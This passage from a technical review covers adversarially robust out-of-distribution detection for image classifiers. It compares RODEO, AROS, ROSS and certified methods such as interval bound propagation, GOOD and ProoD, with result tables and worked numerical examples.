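A one-dimensional version of their theory shows why distant outliers are less useful. Suppose familiar inputs vary around 0 and OOD inputs around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also lie around 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker succeeds on 6.7% of familiar inputs and 6.7% of OOD inputs. If the training outliers lie around 6 instead, the boundary moves to 3. False alarms drop to 0.6%, but the detector now accepts 30.9% of the attacked OOD inputs. Variety matters too, because a detector trained only on outliers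 around 4 would accept almost every OOD input around −4.

RODEO therefore generates varied outliers close to the familiar classes:

1. Find words similar in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and discard those that are too similar. Add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Start from a familiar image and let a diffusion model alter it. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, steers the result towards the new description.
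3. Discard results that still look like the original class.
4. Adversarially train a classifier to tell familiar images from the generated ones.

Mirzaei and colleagues attacked RODEO with 1,000-step PGD, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack. RODEO generates its outliers before deployment, so its score involves no randomness.

Mirzaei and Mathis later tested RODEO, ATD and other detectors under one protocol, with every image attacked at 8/255. AROS is their own method, and CATEX is a detector built on CLIP with no defence against attacks.

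| Method | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100: clean | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: clean | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 11.5% | 43.6% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 57.5% | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% | 61.5% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| CATEX | 88.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
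| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

ATD falls from 69.3% to 37.1%, and RODEO is also below chance. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the change mainly to the harder OOD set, since the earlier averages included handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, RODEO kept an AUC of 85.1% on LSUN's resized scenes. The figures for ALOE and ATD on LSUN and iSUN are less useful because they are identical for both in-distribution sets, probably due to a copying error.

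This retest was not fully independent. Hossein Mirzaei led the work on both RODEO and AROS, and several people who developed ATD also worked on RODEO. Still, their only obvious reason to make RODEO look bad would be to make AROS look better.

### Pulling perturbed features back

AROS is meant to undo the effect of a perturbation inside the network. It starts from a classifier adversarially trained on familiar images and removes the last layer. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples synthetic outliers from the sparse outer regions, so it needs no outlier images.

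A further layer moves each feature vector z according to the differential equation dz/dt = h(z). A point where h is zero is an equilibrium, and it is stable if nearby points move back towards it. For example, in one dimension, dz/dt = −(z − 2) has a stable equilibrium at 2. A perturbation that shifts z from 2 to 2.5 shrinks by a factor of e⁵ over five units of time, leaving z at about 2.003. AROS adds loss terms that encourage this stability around familiar features and synthetic outliers. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the two groups apart.

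The results in the table are far better than those of any other method. AROS's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 inputs rises only from 39.3% to 45.2% under attack. For ImageNet classifiers attacked at 4/255, the AUC stays between 68% and 75%.

But the theory behind AROS does not guarantee these results. By the stability theorem, sufficiently small changes to the features die out, but the theorem doesn't specify how small they must be, or how far a change of 8/255 in the pixels can move the features. The loss also encourages stability only at the training features, so stability isn't guaranteed for new inputs.

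One of AROS's own experiments raises a further doubt. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, the two-sided AUC against CIFAR-100 was still 56.7%. An attacker can usually change an ordinary network's features drastically at this radius, and ATD scored only 2.9% when it used features from an ordinary network. The later layers of AROS receive only the features, so they cannot distinguish an OOD image with a cat's features from a cat. The 56.7% therefore suggests that the stabilising layers hindered the attack's search for a successful perturbation.

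Mirzaei and Mathis aimed every attack at AROS's own detection score and ran PGD for 1,000 steps from ten random starts. This PGD attack is less demanding than it sounds, because they made each step smaller as the number of steps grew. PGD can travel 2.5 times the radius in total, the same as in a ten-step attack with their formula. AutoAttack, which gave 78.9%, is better evidence because one of its four parts needs no gradients. A more direct test would ignore the later layers and change an OOD image until its features match those of a familiar image.

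### A defence that improves under attack

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses no outlier images. It trains a network on adversarially perturbed familiar images and arranges their features on two curved surfaces, so that each class forms a compact group. The detection score depends on the distance from an input's features to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images.

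Adversarial training tends to produce a network whose loss rises sharply when its weights change slightly. Before each update, the method therefore finds the small weight change that raises the loss most, and uses the gradient at that point. This favours solutions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights, which is different from the flatness with respect to the pixels that matters to an attacker.

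On CIFAR-10, the method averaged an AUC of 94.8% and an FPR95 of 27.7% over unattacked inputs and five attacks at 8/255, compared with 87.4% and 42.6% for ATD. Most of the benefit came from adversarial training. Removing it raised the FPR95 to 73.4%, while removing the sharpness-aware step raised it only to 32.4%.

These would be excellent results if the attacks had worked, but several figures suggest that they missed their target:

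- On CIFAR-100, ten steps of PGD raised the defence's AUC from 87.3% to 88.1%.
- On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack did more damage than PGD, leaving an AUC of 93.0% instead of 94.7%.
- PGD hardly affected ATOM on CIFAR-100, where the AUC went from 79.3% to 78.5%. The two-sided attack by Azizmalayeri and colleagues had left ATOM with 8.5%.

The networks and OOD sets differ, but that can hardly explain the whole gap for ATOM. A more likely reason is that the attacks came from a general toolbox for fooling classifiers, and the paper describes no attack on the nearest-neighbour distance. The AUC stayed at 93% or more under longer attacks and AutoAttack, but this is weak evidence of robustness if those attacks also targeted the label. An attack adapted to the detector would move the features of an OOD image towards those of the training images, and the features of a familiar image away from them.

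### Smoothing the score with noise

ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, works with an existing classifier and needs no training. It makes 25 copies of an input, adds random noise to each and computes an ordinary detection score, such as confidence, for every copy. It then combines the median M of these scores with their spread D, the median distance from M. Familiar inputs should have more stable scores, so ROSS rewards a small spread:

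ROSS score = min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) · (1 + λ / D)

T is set so that 95% of held-out familiar images have a median score above it, and λ is 0.05. Suppose T is 0.6. An input with a median of 0.9 and a spread of 0.01 scores 0.6 + 0.3 · 6 = 2.4, while one with the same median and a spread of 0.1 scores 1.05. An input with a median of 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever its spread, because its median is below T.

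The formula adds the bonus only to inputs whose median is already above the threshold T, so a detector that runs at T accepts the same inputs as one that uses the median alone. The spread changes only the ranking among accepted inputs, so any protection at that threshold comes from the median.

Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to resist both attacks that lower the scores of familiar inputs and attacks that raise the scores of OOD inputs. Other detectors of this type do not resist both. PRO, for example, shifts each input to lower its score before classifying it as familiar or OOD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one version of PRO had an AUC of 56.0% under the first attack but only 10.5% under the second.

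| Score, CIFAR-10 | Radius | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 4/255 | 48.7% | 25.1% |
| ROSS with confidence | 4/255 | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Confidence | 8/255 | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| ROSS with confidence | 8/255 | 52.3% | 52.7% |

The improvement at 4/255 is useful. The rise from 3.8% to 52.7% at 8/255 is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that ignored its input and guessed would score 50% under any attack. Adding enough noise moves a detector toward guessing. With a different base score and noise of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.1, the AUC was only 58.8% on unattacked inputs, and attacks at 8/255 lowered it to between 50% and 56%. On CIFAR-100, ROSS with confidence stayed below 40% at 8/255.

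The main attack used PGD to follow the gradient of the underlying score without noise, and Stoica and colleagues then measured ROSS on the resulting inputs. An attacker who knows about the noise would instead average the gradient over many noisy copies, so that each step raises the score for most of them. Stoica and colleagues tried this with five copies at a radius of 4/255 and found it weaker than the main attack, with an AUC about three points higher. They argue that averaging helps only when the noise is much larger. But a gradient averaged over five copies is still erratic, so this result is little evidence of how an attack with hundreds would perform. They also report that attacks without gradients could not reliably lower ROSS's performance at radii up to 8/255.

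The robustness figures for AROS, the sharpness-aware defence and ROSS all come from their developers. ATOM's early results did too, and they collapsed when another group attacked the released models. AROS has the strongest evidence of the three because the attacks used to test it targeted the right score, but the result with an ordinary classifier makes it a good candidate for an outside attack.

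### Do large pretrained models resist these attacks?

Pretraining on large image collections greatly improves detection on clean inputs, but by itself it gives almost no protection against attacks. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested had an AUC of 97.5% on clean inputs and 0.2% under the two-sided attack. On Tiny ImageNet, attacks at only 4/255 lowered its AUC from 92.4% to 22.9% when they changed the familiar images, to 4.0% when they changed the OOD ones and to 0.0% when they changed both.

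Training on text as well as images did not protect CATEX, the detector based on CLIP. It learns two kinds of description for each class, one for the class itself and one for things easily mistaken for it, such as panthers for cats. With ImageNet as the in-distribution set, Mirzaei and Mathis measured clean AUCs between 90.5% and 97.9% on five OOD sets. Under a two-sided attack at 4/255, all five fell to 2.0% or less.

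These failures show that a high clean AUC is no evidence of robustness, even for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images. They do not rule out defending large models, since neither model had any adversarial training.

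## How can low confidence around an outlier be guaranteed?

Guaranteeing low confidence around an outlier requires a proven upper bound on the classifier's confidence for every allowed version of the image. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which trains classifiers to keep this bound low. The guarantees were nearly perfect for a classifier of house numbers but much weaker for CIFAR-10.

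### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack checks one version of an image at a time, and there are far too many versions to check them all. At a radius of 0.01, each pixel value of an ordinary digital image can take up to five brightness levels, so the ball around a single CIFAR picture contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images. The attack suite that broke ATOM evaluated roughly 9,000 per picture. Gradients make the search much better than guessing, but a harmful version may still exist even if the attack finds none.

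A proof covers all the versions of the outlier at once. Finding the network's exact maximum confidence over them is NP-hard, as Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) note in *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Practical proofs instead use an upper bound on that maximum.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit in the network, layer by layer. It starts with the range from z − ε to z + ε for the pixels, cut off at 0 and 1. For a layer with weights W, constants b and an increasing activation function σ, such as ReLU, the next ranges are

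high(k) = σ( W⁺ · high(k−1) + W⁻ · low(k−1) + b )

low(k) = σ( W⁺ · low(k−1) + W⁻ · high(k−1) + b )

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ contains the negative ones. A unit's output is highest when the inputs with positive weights are high and those with negative weights are low, so the first formula combines these two extremes. The second does the reverse to find the lowest output. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the whole calculation takes only two forward passes through the network.

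Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and two hidden units. Its output is the difference between the hidden units, and the radius around the input is 0.1.

| Quantity | Unperturbed value | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
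| h₁ − h₂ | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

The ranges for the hidden units are exact, but the range for the output is twice as wide as it should be. IBP gets its upper limit of 0.5 by combining h₁ = 0.5 with h₂ = 0. The first requires x₁ = 0.6 and the second requires x₁ = 0.4, so no input produces both. To find the true range, note that neither ReLU receives a negative value anywhere in the ball. The output is then

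(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2x₂

The two contributions of x₁ cancel, so the output depends only on x₂. IBP misses the cancellation because it computes a separate range for each unit and doesn't track how the units vary together.

Each further layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and widens them again. Before the activation, the width of a unit's range is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. With 100 inputs and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the ranges become ten times wider at each layer, or 100,000 times after five. Independent random changes to the inputs would mostly cancel, so the resulting change would stay about the same size from layer to layer. ReLU units cut off some of the excess width, but the ceilings for an ordinary deep network can still be useless even when its actual output hardly changes.

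Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that IBP's bounds can be quite loose for general networks but become tight if they are part of the training loss. They used this to keep attacks from changing the predicted labels of familiar images, and GOOD uses it to keep confidence low around outliers.

### From ranges to a ceiling on confidence

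Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so GOOD bounds those differences. The last layer computes each logit as fₖ = Wₖ · h + bₖ, where h holds the outputs of the layer before. The difference between logits k and l is then also a linear function of h, with weights Wₖ − Wₗ, and the interval formula gives it an upper bound:

Dₖₗ = max(Wₖ − Wₗ, 0) · high + min(Wₖ − Wₗ, 0) · low + bₖ − bₗ

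Subtracting the weights first can give a tighter bound on the difference between two logits. Suppose f₁ = h and f₂ = h − 1, with h between 0 and 5. Separate ranges for the two logits would allow a difference of up to 5 − (−1) = 6, while the combined formula gives the true value, 1.

The softmax probability of class k is 1 divided by the sum of exp(fₗ − fₖ) over all classes l. Since fₖ − fₗ is never more than Dₖₗ, each term of that sum is at least exp(−Dₖₗ), so everywhere in the ball

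confidence ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ)

The term for l = k is 1, because Dₖₖ = 0. In a ten-class problem, the ceiling is 1 / (1 + 9/e), or about 23%, if all the other bounds are 1, and about 94% if they are all 5. A barely visible change to the chimpanzee photograph made an OE classifier highly confident, but one version of GOOD guarantees a confidence below 22.7% throughout the ball of radius 0.01 around that photograph.

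### A loss that training can handle

Early in training the bounds are enormous, and minimising the ceiling directly causes numerical problems. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore replaced the sum by K times its smallest term. With D as the largest of all the Dₖₗ, this gives a slightly looser ceiling:

ln(confidence) ≤ D − ln K

In the example where all the bounds are 1, the looser ceiling is e/10, or 27% instead of 23%. Both ceilings are lowest when all logits are equal throughout the ball, so training on the looser, simpler one loses little.

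Even so, D can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss and would drown it out. GOOD dampens it with a logarithm:

outlier loss = ln(D²/2 + 1)

For D = 1,000, the loss is only about 13, and its gradient with respect to D is 0.002. For small D, the loss is close to D²/2, so training keeps reducing the remaining differences. The full objective is the average classification loss on in-distribution images plus λ times the average of this loss on outliers.

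Even with the damping, networks trained on SVHN or CIFAR-10 collapsed to uniform predictions for every input and never recovered when the researchers applied the outlier loss at full strength from the start. The researchers instead started with a classifier already trained with CEDA and gradually raised the radius and λ over the first 200 to 300 of 900 epochs.

### Easier demands for the hardest outliers

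GOOD used Tiny Images as outliers, some of which show CIFAR-10 classes. If an outlier shows a cat, a low ceiling on the whole ball around it also forces down the confidence on genuine cats nearby. The quantile version of GOOD relaxes the loss for such outliers:

1. Compute the outlier loss of every outlier in the batch for the full radius ε.
2. Sort the outliers from the lowest loss to the highest.
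3. Apply the full-radius loss to a share q of them, starting with the lowest.
4. For the rest, compute the same loss with a radius of zero, which penalises confidence at the image itself but not around it.

GOOD-80 has q = 0.8, so in a batch of 128 outliers, 102 get the full-radius loss and 26 get the plain one. GOOD-100 uses the full radius for all of them, and GOOD-0 for none, which makes it a variant of OE. ATOM deals with the same contamination by leaving the hardest outliers out of training, whereas GOOD still trains on them but doesn't require low confidence around them.

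### Strong guarantees for digits and house numbers

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose a radius of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for the first two, with OE's AAUC for comparison. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters.

| In-distribution set | OOD inputs | OE, AAUC | GOOD-100, clean AUC | GOOD-100, AAUC | GOOD-100, GAUC |
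|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 76.8% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 50.9% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 92.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 77.3% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | Smooth noise | 8.0% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

The method does best on SVHN. When the OOD inputs are photographs, the guaranteed AUC is within half a point of the AUC measured under attack, so the worst-case AUC is known almost exactly, and it is close to perfect. The training loss uses only Tiny Images, so it could not ensure low upper bounds on confidence for other image sets. Each bound is proven, but only experiments showed that the bounds stayed low on those sets.

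Low confidence is much harder to guarantee on letters. Without training on letters, GOOD-100 had an average confidence of 27% on unperturbed ones, compared with 88% for OE, which hadn't trained on them either. But the average guaranteed ceiling on GOOD-100's confidence for those letters was 99%, which rules out almost nothing. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the task, since some letters look like digits and a radius of 0.3 allows visible changes to the strokes.

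These guarantees reduce accuracy little, if at all. GOOD-100 classified 98.7% of digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network, and 96.3% of house numbers (SVHN), compared with 95.5%. Guaranteeing correct labels on familiar images reduces accuracy far more. The IBP-trained classifiers of Gowal and colleagues reached only 85.2% on SVHN at a radius of 0.01, and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One plausible reason is that a network can become almost constant around an outlier, which makes its output easy to bound, but around a familiar image, such as a picture of a cat, it has to keep one class reliably ahead of the others.

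### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, accuracy also stayed near 90%, matching an ordinary classifier with this architecture, but OOD detection on unperturbed inputs was worse. The table uses CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| OE | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
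| GOOD-0 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD-40 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Moving from GOOD-80 to GOOD-100 raises the guarantee by 12 points and lowers the clean AUC by 16. On house numbers, the guarantee rises from 38.0% to 56.9%, while the clean AUC falls from 94.0% to 75.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer GOOD-80. GOOD-100 is worse at detecting unperturbed CIFAR-100 images than a classifier trained without outliers.

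GOOD-80 is provably more robust than OE on this set, because its worst-case AUC under attack is at least 42.3% and OE's is at most 11.0%. We can't tell whether it is also more robust than ACET, whose worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 0% and 74.5%.

In absolute terms, though, the guarantees on CIFAR-100 inputs are weak. GOOD-80's is below the 50% of random guessing, and GOOD-100's is only four points above it. The reason is that GOOD-80 is also less confident on genuine CIFAR-10 images, averaging 64.1% compared with 85.1% for OE. Its average ceiling on CIFAR-100 images is low enough to be informative, but at 64.4% it is about the same as its confidence on familiar images.

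GOOD's protection weakens less than ACET's when the changes are larger. When the researchers tripled the radius to 0.03 without retraining, ACET's AAUC against CIFAR-100 fell from 74.5% to 34.5%, while GOOD-80's fell from 48.2% to 36.0%. GOOD-80 still had a GAUC of 32.6%.

The released GOOD-80 network also provides a check on later attacks. Meinke and colleagues tested it at the same radius with the suite that broke ATOM, and found an AAUC of 63.9% against CIFAR-100. The 2020 attacks had already lowered the AAUC to 48.2%, so the later suite's estimate was more than 15 points too high. On their own detector, the suite's estimate could have been at most 1.4 points too high. One likely reason for the larger error is that the 2020 attacks included perturbed images made for other networks. The suite may therefore have overestimated the robustness of ATOM and ACET too.

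### Other outliers and more classes

GOOD did worse when Meinke and colleagues retrained it with OpenImages as outliers, using the original code. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.4% for GOOD-80 and 87.0% for GOOD-100. The trade-off also became less favourable:

| OOD inputs | GOOD-80, clean AUC | GOOD-80, GAUC | GOOD-100, clean AUC | GOOD-100, GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 47.1% | 67.8% | 48.1% |
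| SVHN | 90.8% | 43.4% | 62.6% | 34.9% |

On CIFAR-100, requiring a low upper bound on confidence around every outlier raised guaranteed AUC by one point but lowered clean AUC by nine. On the house-number dataset, it lowered both.

At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, neither version guarantees that even one OOD input from the four main test sets will be rejected under attack. In actual attacks, GOOD-80 still rejected some inputs, accepting 48.8% of attacked house numbers and 84.8% of attacked CIFAR-100 images.

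When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, using the settings that had worked for CIFAR-10, the classifiers had less than 25% accuracy, compared with about 77% for OE. The number of classes may be one reason. Ten classes give 90 logit differences to keep small, while a hundred give 9,900, and GOOD's loss depends on the largest. The training schedule may also have been wrong. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* describes IBP training as sensitive to how quickly the radius and the weight of the interval loss increase, with extensive experiments needed for each new dataset. It is therefore unclear whether other settings would work for CIFAR-100.

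GOOD is also limited to shallow networks, because IBP's upper bounds become too loose in deeper ones. Its CIFAR-10 network has only eight layers, which are very wide to compensate. It takes more memory than a ResNet-50, yet its accuracy is well below the 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches with OE.

### What a GAUC of 0 means

OE, ACET and ATOM all have a GAUC of 0 in these comparisons. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed the ceilings for OE and ACET by IBP, and the average was 100% on every test set. Training does not keep the ranges narrow for these classifiers, so the bounds on the logit differences become huge. Even a bound of 50 on every difference gives a ceiling that differs from 100% only after the twentieth decimal place. No familiar image can have a higher confidence than that, so none of the pairs counts as proved. Meinke and colleagues enter a 0 for ATOM and for their own OE and ACET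 models, because these methods come with no usable ceiling.

A GAUC of 0 therefore means only that nothing has been proved, and there may be no successful attack. In the two-input example, suppose a detector accepts an input when the output is above 0.4. The true maximum is 0.3, so no allowed change can get this input accepted. But IBP's upper bound is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so IBP can't prove this and the input would count as unprotected.

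Of the classifiers in the CIFAR-10 table, OE is known not to be robust because attacks on it succeeded. It is still unknown whether ACET is robust.

Ties can also affect the GAUC. The usual AUC gives half a point when two scores are equal, so a classifier that is equally confident about everything gets 50%. If the computer rounded the confidence on familiar images to 100% and all ceilings were also 100%, this convention would produce a positive GAUC even though nothing had been proved. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked a stricter version that gives no points for ties, and their results did not change.

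### Tighter proofs for networks not trained for them

Some of these zeros come from IBP rather than from the network. Berrada and colleagues developed a proof method for networks that were not trained to have low ceilings. It treats the values in each layer as free variables, scales any mismatch with what the previous layer would produce by a multiplier, and adds the result to the quantity being bounded. For a real input there is no mismatch and the added terms are zero, so the highest value of the whole expression is a valid ceiling whatever the multipliers are. The method then searches for the multipliers that make this ceiling as low as possible.

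In the two-input example, the priced expression is

h₁ − h₂ + θ₁ · (ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − h₁) + θ₂ · (ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − h₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the prices, and h₁ and h₂ can take any values in their IBP ranges. With both prices at zero, the highest value is 0.5, the same as IBP's. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, h₁ and h₂ drop out, which leaves 0.5 − 2x₂ and a ceiling of 0.3, the true maximum. In a larger network the best prices are harder to find, and simple linear ones usually leave a gap. Berrada and colleagues prove that the gap disappears if the prices can be arbitrary functions of the layer's values, but those functions are generally too hard to compute.

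One test of the method used CIFAR-10 classifiers that randomly switch off units (dropout), with the average prediction as the output and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. For three such networks, ordinary bound propagation gave a GAUC of 0.0%. The new method gave between 25.6% and 29.5% for the same three networks, so the zeros reflected only the looseness of the ordinary bounds. Under attack, the AAUC was 61% to 67%.

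The radius in this test was 0.001, a tenth of GOOD's. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker who has to save the picture in that format could not change it. The proofs were also slow, with bound propagation taking a median of 51 to 372 seconds per image, depending on the network, and the new method adding 35 to 49 seconds.

Meinke and colleagues cite the work of Berrada and colleagues as a verification of ACET models, with guarantees significantly weaker than GOOD's. But the only model of this family that Berrada and colleagues describe is a small MNIST network, which their appendix says they trained with CEDA, not ACET. Bound propagation gave this network a GAUC of 5.4% at a radius of 0.04. Their new method reached 23.2%, but on an easier problem, where zero-mean random noise replaces the attacker's chosen perturbation and the ceiling applies to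 the average confidence. This guarantee is non-trivial for a network trained without any bounds, but it doesn't cover deliberate attacks and provides little information about the much larger ACET classifiers for CIFAR-10.

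## Can guarantees come without a loss of accuracy?

A classifier can keep its accuracy and still have guaranteed limits on its confidence around OOD inputs, but so far the guarantees are mostly too weak to rely on. Meinke and colleagues' ProoD (provable out-of-distribution detector) combines an ordinary OE classifier with a small network whose output has a proven upper bound. It classifies CIFAR-10 images as accurately as OE and detects unperturbed OOD inputs about as well. It does better than OE under attack, but its worst-case AUC is below 50% on half of the main test sets. At the usual threshold, an attacker can get nearly every OOD input accepted.

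### Joining a classifier to a certified discriminator

GOOD runs interval bounds through the whole classifier, which limits it to shallow networks. ProoD applies them only to a separate binary discriminator, whose output w(x) estimates the probability that x is familiar. With q(k | x) as the classifier's own probabilities, ProoD predicts

p(k | x) = w(x) · q(k | x) + (1 − w(x)) / K

This is the formula for OE's ideal prediction, now built into the model. The discriminator multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant to each, so it never changes which class has the highest probability. Accuracy therefore depends only on the classifier, which can be any network.

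The classifier's probabilities are never above 1, so everywhere in the ball around an image z

confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · max w(u), with the maximum over all u in B(z, ε)

With ten classes, the confidence is at most 0.9w + 0.1, where w is the discriminator's output. If interval bounds prove that w never exceeds 0.2 in the ball, the confidence there never exceeds 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain.

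Either network can keep the combined confidence low when the other is wrong. The OE classifier usually gives low confidence on an unperturbed OOD input, so the combined confidence is low even if the discriminator is wrong. If the input has been attacked, the classifier may give high confidence, and the discriminator is then needed to keep the combined confidence low.

### Training in two stages

Meinke and colleagues train the two networks one after the other, because training with interval bounds needs a much longer and gentler schedule than training an ordinary classifier.

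1. Train the discriminator. Its output is w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))), where g is a five-layer network. The loss is the average of ln(1 + exp(−g(x))) over in-distribution images plus the average of ln(1 + exp(ḡ(z))) over outliers, where ḡ(z) is the upper bound on g in the ball around z.
2. Freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with the OE loss, applied to the combined prediction p.

The first stage needs only one bound per outlier, while GOOD needs 9,900 for 100 classes. This probably explains why ProoD trained reliably on CIFAR-100, where GOOD failed. The discriminator takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network.

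An operator can also skip the second stage and attach a discriminator to an OE classifier that is already in use. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the GAUC against CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 46.1% to 44.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, it lowered the GAUC by 7 to 12 points.

### What the bias shift trades

The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to familiar images and worst-case outliers, so w tends to be low even for familiar images. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to g after the first stage. If the discriminator is otherwise accurate, adding Δ amounts to assuming that familiar images are e^Δ times as common as OOD ones, or about 20 times for Δ = 3.

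In a ten-class problem, suppose a familiar image has a w of 0.5 and an outlier has a w of at most 0.05. Without a shift, their confidences can't exceed 55% and 14.5%. A shift of 3 raises these limits to 96% and 56%. The higher limits let the classifier's own confidence count for more, which helps on unperturbed inputs, but they also make the guarantee on the outlier much weaker. With a very large shift, w is close to 1 for every input and ProoD becomes plain OE.

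Meinke and colleagues compared whole-number values of the shift Δ from 0 to 6 on held-out images from the outlier collection. Among the shifts that gave a better clean AUC than OE, they chose the one with the highest GAUC. If no shift beat OE, they chose the one with the highest clean AUC. They did not learn the shift during training, because the classification loss rewards high confidence on familiar images and would increase Δ until the guarantee was lost.

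### Results with OpenImages

ProoD and OE had nearly the same accuracy, at 94.99% and 94.91% on CIFAR-10, 77.16% and 77.25% on CIFAR-100, and 97.25% and 97.10% on Restricted ImageNet. The table shows how well the two detect OOD inputs, with a radius of 0.01 for the last two columns. The outliers came from OpenImages for the CIFAR sets and from the remaining ImageNet classes for Restricted ImageNet.

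| In-distribution set | OOD inputs | OE, clean AUC | ProoD, clean AUC | ProoD, GAUC | ProoD, AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
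| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 99.5% | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7% | 99.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 98.0% | 98.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

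The guarantees come with almost no loss of accuracy, since the clean AUC is never more than 1.3 points below OE's. They are also tight, because the GAUC and AAUC differ by at most 1.4 points, which leaves little doubt about the worst-case AUC.

But six of the twelve guarantees are below 50%, which is worse than random guessing, and attacks confirm that the detector is that weak in those cases. On CIFAR-100, the detector rates an attacked OOD input as more familiar than a genuine CIFAR-100 image at least about four times out of five. These results are still better than OE's, whose AAUC is at most 2.7% on the same CIFAR tests.

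ProoD is more than seven points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than GOOD-80 retrained on the same outliers, but somewhat less robust. Their GAUCs are about the same against CIFAR-100, and ProoD's is ten points higher against house numbers. GOOD-80's is clearly higher against classrooms and smooth noise, at 70.6% and 72.9%.

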